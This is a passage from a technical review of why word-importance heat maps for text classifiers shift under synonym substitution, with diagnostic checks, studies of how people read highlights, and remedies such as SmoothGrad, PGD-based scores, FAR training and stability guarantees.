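Chen and Ji also co-authored Sinha's paper, but here they treat unstable scores as a fault of the model and don't address whether the scoring method is reliable. In their example, a model correctly labels a film review positive because of the word "clever", but labels the altered review positive because of "cinema", a neutral word. The same weakness leads it to mislabel another review. Adversarial training doesn't prevent this, because it rewards the correct label whichever words the model relies on.

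This makes the results ambiguous. The hardened model may have relied on different words after substitution even though its labels were steadier, or its reasoning may have stayed steady while the integrated gradients scores changed. In Chen and Ji's tests on SST-2, the same scoring method gave a correlation of 0.64 for DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, and 0.35 for BERT. A stability figure for integrated gradients is therefore misleading without the name of the model.

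### A diagnostic procedure

For a particular pair of texts, a tester can often find out more about whether the model or the scoring method changed. The following checks assume that the synonym swap is fair and that the scores changed by more than they vary between reruns.

The tester first compares the model's outputs for the original and substituted texts, using the logits for all labels as well as the probability of the predicted one. If the outputs differ by more than the chosen tolerance, the pair is not evidence against the scoring method. If they are close, the model may still have reached them in different ways, so the tester has to check further.

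Next, compare the model's internal representations, which are the lists of numbers that each layer passes on. A practical choice is the position from which the model computes its output, usually the start marker in BERT and the last token in a generative model. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, give an example of why this is useful. They trained a small network to separate two classes of points and moved some points slightly. The predicted class stayed the same, but the representations of some moved points resembled those of the other class. They argue that explanations should differ in such cases, and propose dividing the relative change in the scores by the relative change in the representation:

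$$\frac{\lVert (a-b)/a\rVert}{\max\big(\lVert (h-\tilde h)/h\rVert,\ \epsilon\big)} .$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the old and new scores, $h$ and $\tilde h$ are the old and new representations, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The divisions inside the norms are entry by entry. A high value means the scores changed much more than the representation, which points to the scoring method. Agarwal and colleagues tested the measure on tables of personal data. On text, the many words with scores near zero would dominate the measure, because dividing by a tiny score inflates any change. It is therefore safer to look at the change in scores and the change in representation separately.

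The distance between two representations is also hard to interpret without a baseline. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) used the distance between unrelated inputs. They altered images shown to models that answer questions about pictures. In a 2-billion-parameter model, shifting or cropping the image left the cosine similarity of the representations at about 0.99, while printing text over it lowered the similarity to 0.87. Printed text could change the representation almost as much as switching to an unrelated image, even when the answer stayed the same. For a synonym test, the tester can compare the distance between the two versions with distances between unrelated texts that have the same label. If the distances are similar, the model probably processed the two versions differently.

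A small distance is weaker evidence, especially at a single layer. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, researchers could read the number 10 from Llama's internal state before layer 26 for two wordings of the instruction, but the model answered 14 to one and 10 to the other. The tester should therefore compare several layers. Even a large distance may only mean that the internal state encodes which synonym was in the input, without the model using that difference.

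The most direct check is to delete the words whose ranks changed and record how far the output falls after each deletion. If word A ranked first before the swap and word B ranks first after it, the check needs three separate deletions from each text: A alone (or its synonym, if A was swapped), B alone, and both together.

| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Deleting A has the same effect in both texts, and so does deleting B | The model's reliance on the words did not change, so the scoring method is at fault |
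| A matters more in the old text and B in the new one | The model changed, and the new scores may be right |
| Neither matters much alone, but deleting both matters equally in both texts | The words are redundant, and the method moved credit between them |
| No deletion matters in either text | Other words are enough for the output, so neither heat map shows what it needed |

In the toy model, deleting "tedious" or "dull" alone never lowers the output by more than 0.02, but deleting both lowers it by 1.00 before the swap to "exasperating" and by 0.98 after it. The model relies on the pair about as much as before, and only the division of credit between the two words has changed.

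Deletion also has limits, because it creates texts that may be unlike the model's training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts scores as faithful only if they predict, within a tolerance, the effects of changes to the input, and only for kinds of change that the model was trained to handle. A tester usually can't retrain the model, but can remove the words in two ways, such as deleting them and replacing them with neutral words, and trust the result only if both agree. Deleting a few random words from each text shows how much the output changes when any word is missing.

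The final check is to compute scores for the same two texts with a second method from a different family. LIME or Shapley values would be a good choice if the first method was integrated gradients. Occlusion would mostly repeat the deletion check, and gradient times input shares too many weaknesses with integrated gradients. If only the first method's scores change, that method is the likely cause. If both methods shift credit to the same new words, the model is more likely to have changed, although redundant words can also make both methods shift together, as they did in the toy model. If the methods disagree about both texts, neither heat map reliably shows which word mattered.

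When the checks conflict, the deletion results should count for more than the representations, because deletion tests the disputed words directly. Some pairs will remain undecided. For a set of a hundred unstable pairs, the tester can report how many trace back to the model, how many to the scoring method, and how many can't be confidently attributed to either, with separate counts for short and long texts or for each label. This would give the graded account of faithfulness that Jacovi and Goldberg asked for.

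## What unstable scores do to a reader

An importance score applies to one word in one text, but people usually want to learn something more general from a heat map. Someone who sees "tedious" in red in "a sometimes tedious film" will probably infer that the classifier reacts to words like "tedious", and will expect "exasperating" to be red if it replaces "tedious". If it isn't, the inference fails. Accurate heat maps can be hard to use for this reason, since both sets of scores may be correct for their own texts.

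The reader may still predict the next label correctly. The film classifier called both phrases negative, as a reader would expect from the first heat map. But a reader who relies on the scores to explain the label can be misled. In the toy model, gradient times input gave all the credit to "tedious", so a reader would expect the output to change sharply if that word were removed, but it would barely change. After the swap to "exasperating", the credit moves to "dull", and a reader would be just as wrong to expect that word to be decisive.

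### From one word to similar words

In 1987, the psychologist Roger Shepard proposed that people's tendency to extend a property from one thing to another falls roughly exponentially as the two seem less alike. *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (2023) confirmed this with 605,019 human judgments of natural images. If it also holds for words in a heat map, readers will be most confident in assuming that a word's score applies to its near-synonyms, and unstable scores make that assumption unreliable.

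Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, applied Shepard's law to heat maps of images. They propose that people start by expecting the AI to decide as they would, and then compare its heat map with the one they would have drawn themselves. For an input $x$, a heat map $e$ and a label $c$, the reader's belief that the AI chose $c$ is

$$P(c\mid e,x)=\frac{P(c\mid x)\,\exp[-\lambda(1-\mathrm{sim}_c)]}{\sum_{c'}P(c'\mid x)\,\exp[-\lambda(1-\mathrm{sim}_{c'})]} .$$

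Here $P(c\mid x)$ is the belief without a heat map, $\mathrm{sim}_c$ is the cosine similarity between $e$ and the heat map people would draw for $c$, and $\lambda$ sets how fast belief falls as the two diverge. Participants guessed which of two labels an image classifier had chosen for each of 89 images, 59 of which it had misclassified. The theory's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.86 with their answers.

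Nobody has tested the formula on text, and the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a reader initially finds two labels equally likely and $\lambda=4$. If the heat map has a similarity of 0.9 to what the reader would highlight for "negative" and 0.2 to what they would highlight for "positive", the reader's belief in "negative" is 94%. If a synonym changes these similarities to 0.4 and 0.5, that belief drops to 40%, although the model's output has hardly changed. Most software also displays the label, so the instability would mainly harm the reader's predictions for similar texts.

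Hase and Bansal (2020) ran the closest test on text in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. Students with some training in computer science or statistics saw a film review, its true label, the classifier's label and an explanation, then predicted how the classifier would label an altered version. In one review, "sucks" became "bothers". LIME had given "sucks" a score of −0.23, but the positive scores of "funny" and "moment" outweighed it. The students could reason that a similar word would have a similar effect and that the label would stay positive. Among those shown LIME or one other type of explanation, three of six answers were correct before they saw it and five of six were correct afterwards.

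In another review, "bittersweet" became "teary", "rich" became "vibrant" and "human" became "devoid", and the label changed from positive to negative. Only 7 of 13 answers were correct, and no explanation helped. LIME had listed all three words, but their scores were below 0.04 in absolute value, which gave no hint that replacing them would matter. However, "devoid" is not a synonym for "human", so this example is not clear evidence that inferring from one word to a similar one fails.

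Across all the text tasks, LIME raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point, with a 95% interval from roughly −9 to 11. Hase and Bansal also found no evidence that students gave higher ratings to the explanations that helped them predict correctly. The students saw scores only for the original review, so the experiment tested how well people generalise from one heat map, not how they respond when the scores change.

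### The symptom checker

XAIFooler gives the example of a patient with a rash and joint pain. Changing "gets" to "becomes" and "regularly" to "consistently" moved "joint" from third to eleventh in the importance ranking, while the diagnosis stayed "peptic ulcers".

A clinician who reads only the top five words of the first heat map would conclude that joint pain was one of the main reasons for the diagnosis. The clinician might then reject the diagnosis, because joint pain isn't a typical symptom of an ulcer, or ask about painkillers, because some that people take for sore joints can cause ulcers. In the second heat map, "joint" isn't even in the top ten, so the clinician would conclude that joint pain had played little part and would have no reason to follow up either idea.

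The patient reported the same symptoms in both versions, so the clinician's next step would depend on whether the text said "regularly" or "consistently". In practice the clinician would see only one version and would have no sign that a synonym could change the ranking. Deleting "joint" from both versions, as in the diagnostic procedure above, would show whether the classifier relied on it.

### How people read the colours

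Readers can misjudge importance even when the scores are stable. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short review sentences with coloured words. The crowdworkers rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The scores were random, so they could affect the ratings only through the colours.

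Colour had by far the strongest effect on ratings. Among words of the same colour, ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters, probably because a longer word has a larger coloured area, and then fell. Words with a strongly positive or negative meaning also got higher ratings, which suggests that participants were influenced by their own opinion of which words should matter. Participants also compared colours within the sentence. One counted four shades, decided that the word had the third darkest and gave it a 3.

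A second study, with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, confirmed the effect of word length, although its ratings levelled off only at around 15 letters. A third study, with 60 people and real integrated gradients scores, also confirmed it. Replacing the colours with bars of different heights removed the length effect but not the effect of a word's rank within the sentence.

Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, then tested whether the colour of one word affects how people read the word next to it. They used 150 Wikipedia sentences and the same rating question, with random scores for 64 participants and estimated Shapley values for another 36. Word length and neighbouring words affected the ratings in both groups.

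With random scores, a strongly coloured word made the next word seem more important if the two formed a phrase, as "New" and "York" do. Otherwise, a strongly coloured neighbour on either side made a word seem less important. With Shapley values, only the right-hand neighbour within a phrase had a significant effect, and its direction depended on the score of the rated word. The study, which Jacovi and colleagues call only a "proof of existence", shows that neighbours can distort how people read a heat map, but a tester can't use it to predict the direction of the distortion.

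### How the two effects add up

A synonym can therefore change a reader's impression by changing the scores or by changing how the same scores look. Let $R(a,x)$ be the importance that a reader sees in a given word when the scores $a$ colour the text $x$. If the scores are $b$ for the altered text $\tilde x$, the total change is

$$R(b,\tilde x)-R(a,x)=\big[R(b,\tilde x)-R(a,\tilde x)\big]+\big[R(a,\tilde x)-R(a,x)\big].$$

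The first bracket is the effect of the new scores, and the second is the effect of the new wording with the old scores. In the symptom checker, "becomes" has seven letters and "gets" has four, so "becomes" would probably look slightly more important at the same colour, which is an effect of wording and belongs in the second bracket. If the score for "becomes" also fell, the larger coloured area could partly hide the fall.

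A change in one word's score can affect how important a reader thinks a neighbouring word is, even if the neighbour's own score hasn't changed. In the phrase "joint pain", for example, if the colour of "joint" fades, the results for random scores suggest that "pain" will also seem less important. A similarity measure that compares scores word by word would not detect this effect.

A tester can separate the two effects by showing some people the altered text with its own scores and others the same text with the original text's scores. The order of the heat maps should vary between participants, because Schuff and colleagues found that ratings drifted upwards over the 150 sentences.

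### Whether instability leads to mistakes

No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether instability under synonym substitution leads readers to make mistakes. Such a test would show people heat maps for a text and its near-synonymous version, giving some people stable scores and others unstable ones, and count their mistakes. In recent work, *CafGa* (2025) instead had participants choose the most helpful of three explanations of a language model's output, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that evaluations of highlighted words have mainly measured faithfulness.

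The most relevant indirect evidence comes from Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*. Their participants, 173 in all, tried to lower a classifier's confidence that a hotel review was genuine or fake by rewording the review without changing the experience it described. During practice, most groups saw highlighted words that updated as they typed. In the test rounds the highlights were gone, so people had to apply what they had learned to new reviews. These are the average reductions in BERT's confidence, in percentage points:

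| Explanation during practice | Practice | Test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7 | 9.2 |
| LIME | 10.2 | 6.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 16.5 | 10.4 |
| Fixed word weights | 22.6 | 14.9 |
| Fixed word weights and a list of cue words | 29.9 | 23.6 |

Arora and colleagues took the fixed weights from a simple linear model they had trained to imitate BERT. Each word has the same weight in every review, so what a reader learns from one review applies to the next. Integrated gradients helped people only while they could see the scores, perhaps because scores that vary from text to text are hard to learn from.

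However, the experiment didn't isolate the effect of stability. In the test, the advantage from the fixed weights alone fell just short of statistical significance. The large gain came when people also saw a list of the 20 strongest words for each label, which is extra information. None of the explanations made people significantly better at guessing the classifier's label.

The participants acted on the highlights. In the LIME group, 67% of the words that participants replaced first were in the most strongly highlighted fifth, compared with about 20% expected by chance. If substituting a synonym changes which words are highlighted, it will probably also change which words people try to replace.

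Studies differ on whether random highlights lower people's trust in a model. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, recruited 327 people to judge whether tweets were offensive, helped by a classifier that highlighted four words per tweet. When the classifier was right 76% of the time, highlighting random words lowered trust, but highlighting the decisive words did not. When it was right 97% of the time, both kinds of highlighting lowered trust. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), people who saw random heat maps over photographs didn't trust the predictions significantly less, and rated the random maps 4.71 out of 7 for quality, compared with 5.37 for good ones. Random highlights are unfaithful as well as inconsistent, so neither result shows the effect of instability alone.

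People seem to react to inconsistencies they can see. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) reports that experts' trust dropped considerably when two models gave very different explanations for the same student, but not when the same conflicting explanations supposedly came from human teaching assistants.

Distrusting an inconsistent explanation can be useful. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people agreed with a chatbot's wrong answers significantly less often (69.7% of the time) when its written explanation contradicted itself. But the study didn't include contradictory explanations of correct answers. Heat maps can be unstable even when the label is correct, so a reader who noticed the instability might reject a correct label.

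A direct experiment on how unstable scores affect readers would have to be large. In Hase and Bansal's tests, people correctly predicted about 63% of the labels on text before they saw explanations. An experiment would need about 1,400 answers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 63% and 68%, and more if each person gave several answers. Hase and Bansal's LIME group for text had 190 answers.

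### When a rough list is enough

Some readers only want to know roughly which words were relevant, and they may lose little. Burger and colleagues measured how many of the top three words in descriptions of symptoms stayed in the top three. Converted from shares to numbers of words, their averages are:

| Classifier | Rerun, same text | Random swaps | Worst-case search |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
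| BERT | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| RoBERTa | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.0 |

Random swaps removed at most about 0.15 of a highlighted word beyond what a rerun of LIME would change. Even the search removed less than half a word. These descriptions are short, so a clinician can read the whole text and use the heat map as a second opinion. A missing highlight matters more in a long document, where people may read only the highlighted passages.

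Highlights may also influence decisions less than other explanations do. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), written explanations and bar charts persuaded more people to accept a correct AI suggestion than highlights did, although mainly among people without AI experience. If readers give highlights little weight, unstable highlights will mislead them less.

Burger and colleagues also found that some texts were much easier to disrupt than others, so some readers will see explanations that are less stable than the average. If "joint" drops out of the top three words, the overlap is two thirds, close to the average after a search. That loss is tolerable for someone who wants a general idea of the relevant symptoms, but not for a clinician who has to decide whether to ask about joint pain.

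## Making the scores more stable

The right remedy depends on what moved the scores. More samples help against sampling noise. A different scoring method may help if the old one shifted credit between words even though the model still uses them in the same way. If the model relies on other words after the swap, only a change to the model will help. Retraining a model takes far more compute than rerunning LIME, so a tester should try more samples or a different scoring method first.

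### Removing sampling noise

For LIME and sampled Shapley values, the simplest remedy is to draw more altered texts. The random error shrinks with the square root of their number, so halving it takes four times as many model runs. If two words have true scores of 0.35 and 0.33, and the error in each has a standard deviation of 0.02, the estimated scores put them in the wrong order 24% of the time. This falls to 8% with four times as many samples and 0.2% with sixteen times as many. When scores are even closer, showing the words as tied takes less computation than separating them.

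Short texts don't need sampling, because their Shapley values can be computed exactly. A 12-word text takes $2^{12}=4{,}096$ model runs, fewer than the 5,000 altered texts that LIME sampled by default in tests by Burger and colleagues.

Fixing the random seed makes repeated runs on the same text give identical scores without extra computation. The scores still contain the error from that one random draw, but readers can no longer notice it because the runs don't differ. A shared seed is still useful for comparing two versions of a text with the same number of words, as described earlier.

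Taking more samples brings the scores closer to the method's exact values, but those values may themselves be unstable. In the toy model that outputs the larger of two numbers, even the exact Shapley values changed order when "exasperating" replaced "tedious".

### Averaging over noise or synonyms

Gradient scores involve no sampling, but averaging can still steady them. SmoothGrad, one of the methods compared earlier, averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the text. In the toy model, the plain gradient jumps from (1, 0) to (0, 1) after the swap. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ on each number, the average gradient for the first word is the probability that its noisy number is still the larger one:

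$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{u-v}{\sigma\sqrt2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The second word gets the rest. The last column of the table shows a text in which the first word has a clear lead.

| Noise | $u=1.00$, $v=0.98$ | $u=0.96$, $v=0.98$ | $u=1.00$, $v=0.70$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.56, 0.44 | 0.44, 0.56 | 0.98, 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.51, 0.49 | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.66, 0.34 |

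Noise of $\sigma = 0.1$ reduces the change in each word's score after the synonym swap from 1 to 0.11. It also limits the change in the averaged gradient to at most $1/(\sigma\sqrt\pi)=5.6$ times the distance between two inputs, whereas there was no finite limit without noise. The ranking still flips because "dull" has the larger value after the swap. Noise of 0.5 makes the scores in the near tie even more stable, but it gives a word that alone determines the output only two thirds of the credit.

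SmoothGrad also adds sampling noise. With 50 noisy copies, the standard deviation of the 0.56 is 0.07, so the wrong word comes first about a fifth of the time. A thousand copies nearly eliminate this error but require a thousand gradients instead of one.

SmoothGrad's noise level is hard to choose for real text. BERT's embeddings have 768 entries, so noise of 0.1 on each entry moves an embedding by about 2.8, usually to a point that doesn't correspond to any word. In Ding and Koehn's tests on language models, SmoothGrad was more consistent than gradient times input on the transformer but less consistent on the QRNN.

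Averaging over actual synonyms avoids the meaningless points. The tester writes $m$ versions of the text, computes scores for each and averages them position by position. If the set for the toy model consists of the "tedious" and "exasperating" versions, the average gradient is (0.5, 0.5) whichever word the user typed. In practice, a program would find somewhat different synonyms for the two words. If the two sets have $s$ versions in common, the averages can differ by at most

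$$\left(1-\frac{s}{m}\right)\times\text{the largest difference between any two versions}.$$

With 15 of 20 versions in common, the averaged scores therefore change by at most a quarter of that difference. Averaging requires 20 heat maps instead of one, and the synonyms have to be fair. The average also describes a family of texts, so it can hide that the model treats the user's own wording unusually. Showing the spread next to each average would reveal this. There appears to be no published test of such averaging against synonym swaps.

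### Following the gradient for several steps

Yin and colleagues proposed scores based on projected gradient descent, a technique for finding small changes that fool a model. Starting from the text's embeddings $e^{(0)}$, the method repeatedly moves them in the direction that lowers the output score fastest:

$$e^{(j)}=\mathcal P\big(e^{(j-1)}-\alpha\nabla s_y(e^{(j-1)})\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\mathcal P$ pulls the embeddings back whenever they leave a small ball around the original text. A word's score is the distance its embedding has moved after 50 steps. This version is called VaPGD. A second version, PGDInp, multiplies the movement by the original embedding, just as gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the embedding. With a single step, both reduce to ordinary gradient scores.

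The toy model shows why several steps help. The first step lowers "tedious" below "dull", so the second lowers "dull", and the steps keep alternating between the two. With a ball of radius 0.5 and steps of 0.1, the scores after 50 steps are (0.33, 0.38) before the swap and (0.38, 0.33) after it. The swap still reverses the order of the scores, and here the order also depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even, but each score changes by only 0.05.

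On BERT, the results for stability and for the removal test, in which a larger fall in the output is better, were as follows:

| Method | SST-2, stability | SST-2, removal | Yelp, stability | Yelp, removal | AGNews, stability | AGNews, removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.850 | 0.371 | 0.798 | 0.273 | 0.843 | 0.251 |
| VaPGD | 0.853 | 0.373 | 0.832 | 0.285 | 0.869 | 0.256 |
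| Gradient times input | 0.336 | 0.257 | 0.559 | 0.240 | 0.390 | 0.081 |
| PGDInp | 0.605 | 0.390 | 0.628 | 0.275 | 0.590 | 0.205 |

VaPGD was the most stable of the methods tested, but its advantage over the gradient norm is negligible on SST-2 and small on the other two datasets. PGDInp is a much clearer improvement on gradient times input, with better results on both tests. Part of the reason may be that gradients can be close to zero at the original text. For the sentence "A very funny movie.", gradient times input gave every word almost the same score, whereas PGDInp ranked "funny" first. On a BiLSTM, where gradient times input was already fairly stable, PGDInp changed stability little, from 0.692 to 0.713 on SST-2 and from 0.810 to 0.806 on Yelp.

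Computing the scores takes 50 gradients per text, about as many as integrated gradients with 50 points. The tester also has to choose the size of the ball. Yin and colleagues chose from four values by trying them on 50 development texts. VaPGD is hardly worth the extra work for someone who already uses gradient norms. PGDInp is probably a better choice than gradient times input on BERT, although the plain gradient norm is more stable than PGDInp and takes less computation.

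### Replacing words instead of deleting them

Deletion methods run the model on broken sentences, and its behaviour there may be erratic. Input marginalization, a variant of occlusion from 2020, instead fills each gap with words that BERT suggests. The score of word $i$ is

$$\operatorname{logodds} f(x)-\operatorname{logodds}\sum_{w}p(w\mid x_{-i})\,f(x_{-i},w),$$

where $f$ is the classifier's probability for the label, $p$ is the probability that BERT gives to the filler $w$, and $\operatorname{logodds}(q)=\log_2\frac{q}{1-q}$. The original study reported that this method beat occlusion.

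Pham, Bui and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Double Trouble* (2021) and found no evidence for this. The original test replaced the top-scoring words with BERT's suggestions, just as the scoring method does. On SST-2, input marginalization did best on that test, with 0.492 against 0.507 for plain deletion (lower is better). When the test deleted the words instead, plain deletion did better, with 0.424 against 0.473.

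They then used tests that were less similar to either method. One removes the highest-scored words from all the training texts and retrains the classifier, on the theory that accuracy should drop most when the highest-scored words are the ones that matter. With 10% of the words removed, accuracy fell to 74.6% for plain deletion and 76.2% for input marginalization, but the two methods did not differ significantly at 20% and 30%. Plain deletion's scores also matched the words that people had highlighted more closely. On long reading-comprehension passages, its F1 was 0.23, compared with 0.09 for input marginalization.

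The formula causes part of the problem. In "hot air balloons", BERT can guess "hot" from the other words with a probability of 0.9997. BERT therefore nearly always fills in the original word, and the score is close to zero however much the classifier depends on "hot". The score stayed near zero even after Pham and colleagues replaced the classifier's last layer with random numbers. Such scores can be very stable under synonym swaps, because a word that is easy to guess before the swap will often be easy to guess after it, but we learn nothing about the classifier from this stability. The score in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* has the same weakness, because it also averages over the tokens that fit the rest of the prompt.

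Filling gaps makes more sense when a method deletes many words at once. Removing a single word lowered the classifiers' accuracy by only 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the dataset, while LIME's random deletions lowered it by 16 to 26 points. When BERT filled LIME's gaps, the scores did slightly but consistently better on the retraining tests but agreed slightly less with human highlights, with an F1 of 0.557 instead of 0.568. Pham and colleagues did not test synonym swaps, so it's unclear whether more natural fillers make LIME more stable. Filling the gaps also requires running BERT one or more times for every altered text.

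### Scoring phrases

If credit jumps between redundant words, the tester can score them as one group. In the toy model, the pair's score then changes only as much as the output does, with either occlusion or integrated gradients. Credit may still move between the two words, but the group's score does not show this.

Groups also suit words that only have an effect in combination. Yin and colleagues give an example in which "not" and "hold" together make a sentence negative, yet the removal test ranks "hold" below "will". Grouping also greatly reduces the computation needed for Shapley values, since a 20-word sentence divided into five phrases has 32 subsets instead of more than a million.

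Grouping words gives the reader less detail. In the extreme case, the whole text is one group, and its score is as stable as the output itself but doesn't show how much any single word matters. Redundant words may also be far apart, since a reviewer can give two reasons for disliking a film in different paragraphs. Grouping neighbouring words won't help with these, so the tester would have to group words by meaning. The tester should fix the groups before anyone sees the scores, and use the same groups for the original and altered texts. Otherwise the tester could choose groups that happen to look stable.

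Little direct evidence supports this remedy. Pham and colleagues suggest that input marginalization might work better on phrases, because removing several neighbouring words affects the classifier more, but they didn't test this. Scores for larger units can also be unstable, as they were for whole conversation turns in *Beyond Unsafe Detection*.

### Smoother activations

The remaining remedies change the model. The simplest replaces ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero, with Softplus, which rounds it:

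$$\mathrm{Softplus}_\beta(z)=\frac{\ln(1+e^{\beta z})}{\beta}.$$

With $\beta=10$, the toy model's gradient changes from (0.55, 0.45) to (0.45, 0.55) after the swap, almost the same result as SmoothGrad with noise of 0.1. This method needs only one gradient and adds no sampling noise. However, the output for the original text rises from 1.00 to 1.06 because the model is now slightly different. If the company that runs the classifier keeps using the ReLU version, the heat map describes a different model from the one the company runs.

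Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that Softplus considerably lowered the infidelity of integrated gradients in an image classifier. Their text experiments used an ordinary BERT. BERT and the Llama models already have smooth activation functions, so switching to Softplus would help most language models little.

### Training the model to keep its scores steady

A more thorough approach trains the model so that synonyms change its importance scores less. Ivankay, Rigotti and Frossard (2023), in *DARE*, tried this on three kinds of medical text: abstracts about cancer, patients' reviews of drugs, and discharge summaries from intensive care. They compared ordinary training with adversarial training and with a method called FAR, which they adapted from images. For each training text $x$, FAR searches for a difficult altered version $\tilde x$ and then minimises

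$$(1-\delta)\,\ell(\tilde x)+\delta\,d\big(a(\tilde x),a(x)\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the classification error and $d$ is the distance between the two lists of integrated gradients scores. The weight $\delta$ was 0.85 for the cancer abstracts and 0.7 for the drug reviews, so most of the pressure was on the scores.

To test the result, a greedy search changed up to 5% of the words, or 0.5% in the very long discharge summaries. It took its substitutes from masked language models, in most cases ones trained on medical text. These are the average cosine similarities between the old and new scores, along with each classifier's F1 on unaltered texts:

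| Texts and measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | FAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer abstracts, integrated gradients | 0.06 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Cancer abstracts, plain gradient | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Cancer abstracts, attention | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Cancer abstracts, F1 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Drug reviews, integrated gradients | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Drug reviews, plain gradient | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
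| Drug reviews, attention | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Drug reviews, F1 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Discharge summaries, integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.00 | not reported |
| Discharge summaries, F1 | 0.64 | 0.60 | not reported |

FAR had a large effect, which carried over to gradients and attention weights even though the training used only integrated gradients. Adversarial training helped integrated gradients on the cancer abstracts but had almost no effect on the other two datasets. This fits Chen and Ji's finding that the effect of adversarial training is inconsistent.

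The improvement did not reduce accuracy on the drug reviews. On the cancer abstracts, F1 fell by nine points, mainly because the classifier assigned more wrong labels, which lowered its precision from 0.78 to 0.62. There were only 1,852 of these abstracts, compared with 215,063 drug reviews, which may explain some of the difference. The similarity for the cancer abstracts also varied widely between texts, with a standard deviation of 0.26 around the average of 0.65, so some heat maps still changed a lot.

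The test also favours FAR somewhat, because FAR was trained with the same search program, substitutes and limit on changed words. Ivankay and colleagues warn that a stronger search might still find harmful swaps. The advantage was smaller for the drug reviews, where the training search looked only for versions that raised the classification error and ignored the scores, so that result is more convincing.

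A more serious problem is that some of the substitutions change the medical meaning. In a review of a diabetes drug, the program changed "blood sugar control" to "blood pressure control". In a review of an antidepressant, "sexual dysfunction" became "nerve dysfunction". A model that learns to keep its scores the same after such changes may learn to ignore differences that matter to a doctor. Ivankay and colleagues didn't check whether the scores became more faithful, and left that to future work.

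Training with FAR also takes a lot of computation and memory, because it has to search for altered texts and differentiate through the scoring method. For the cancer abstracts, the batch size fell from 128 to 4. Ivankay and colleagues used four A100 graphics processors and reported no FAR results for the discharge summaries, which are up to 4,096 tokens long. Nobody could apply FAR to a commercial chatbot without access to its weights.

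### What can be guaranteed

A search that finds no harmful swap doesn't prove that none exists. *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues, 2021) does offer a proof, but it covers the predicted label, not the scores. Its method looks for the smallest set of words that, if kept fixed, guarantees the label will stay the same under any permitted change to the other words.

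The permitted changes form a box around each of the other words. The box is just large enough to contain the embeddings of the word's $k$ nearest neighbours, often 15 or 25, and includes all the points in between. If ten words can change and each has 25 neighbours, the proof covers more than 95 trillion combinations of actual words. Software for verifying neural networks either proves that the label holds everywhere in the boxes or returns a counterexample, in which case the method tries another set of words.

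The guarantee covers the label but not the importance scores, and it doesn't apply when a word inside the chosen set is replaced. In the toy model, suppose the label is "negative" whenever the output is above 0.5. Either "tedious" or "dull" is then enough by itself, so both are correct smallest explanations, and a program could return one for the original text and the other after a swap. But if the explanation is "dull", the reader knows that replacing "tedious" with any of its neighbours will leave the label unchanged, which a heat map can't guarantee.

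The method works only for very small models. The largest one tested had six layers, five numbers per embedding and about 20,000 parameters; BERT has thousands of times as many parameters. The texts had at most 100 words. In one set of tests, which let each embedding move by a fixed distance, the faster of two algorithms took an average of 8 seconds for a distance of 0.01 and 42 minutes for 0.1. Some texts exceeded a two-hour limit.

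Still, the proofs show that sampling can be misleading. Anchors, a popular method, also looks for sets of words that are sufficient for a label, but it checks them only on random variations. The sets it found for fully connected networks on SST preserved the label in 99.6% of those variations, but only 12.5% of the sets were provably sufficient. La Malfa and colleagues' method can repair a failed set by adding the fewest words needed to make it provably sufficient.

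Later work extends to larger models but gives weaker guarantees. Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, average a model's predictions over many randomly masked copies of the input. The averaged model's output can't change sharply when a few words are added or removed, so stability can be proved for explanations from methods such as LIME. The guarantee applies only to the averaged model, which becomes less accurate under strong masking.

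Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, do without this smoothing. They start with a text in which only the highlighted words are visible, reveal up to $r$ more words at random, and record how often the prediction stays the same. They call this share the stability rate. With

$$N\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

random trials, the measured rate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one with probability at least $1-\delta$. For a margin of 5 percentage points and 95% confidence, $N$ is 738, whatever the size of the model. The procedure needs only the model's predictions. They also show that mild masking can make explanations more stable at little cost in accuracy.

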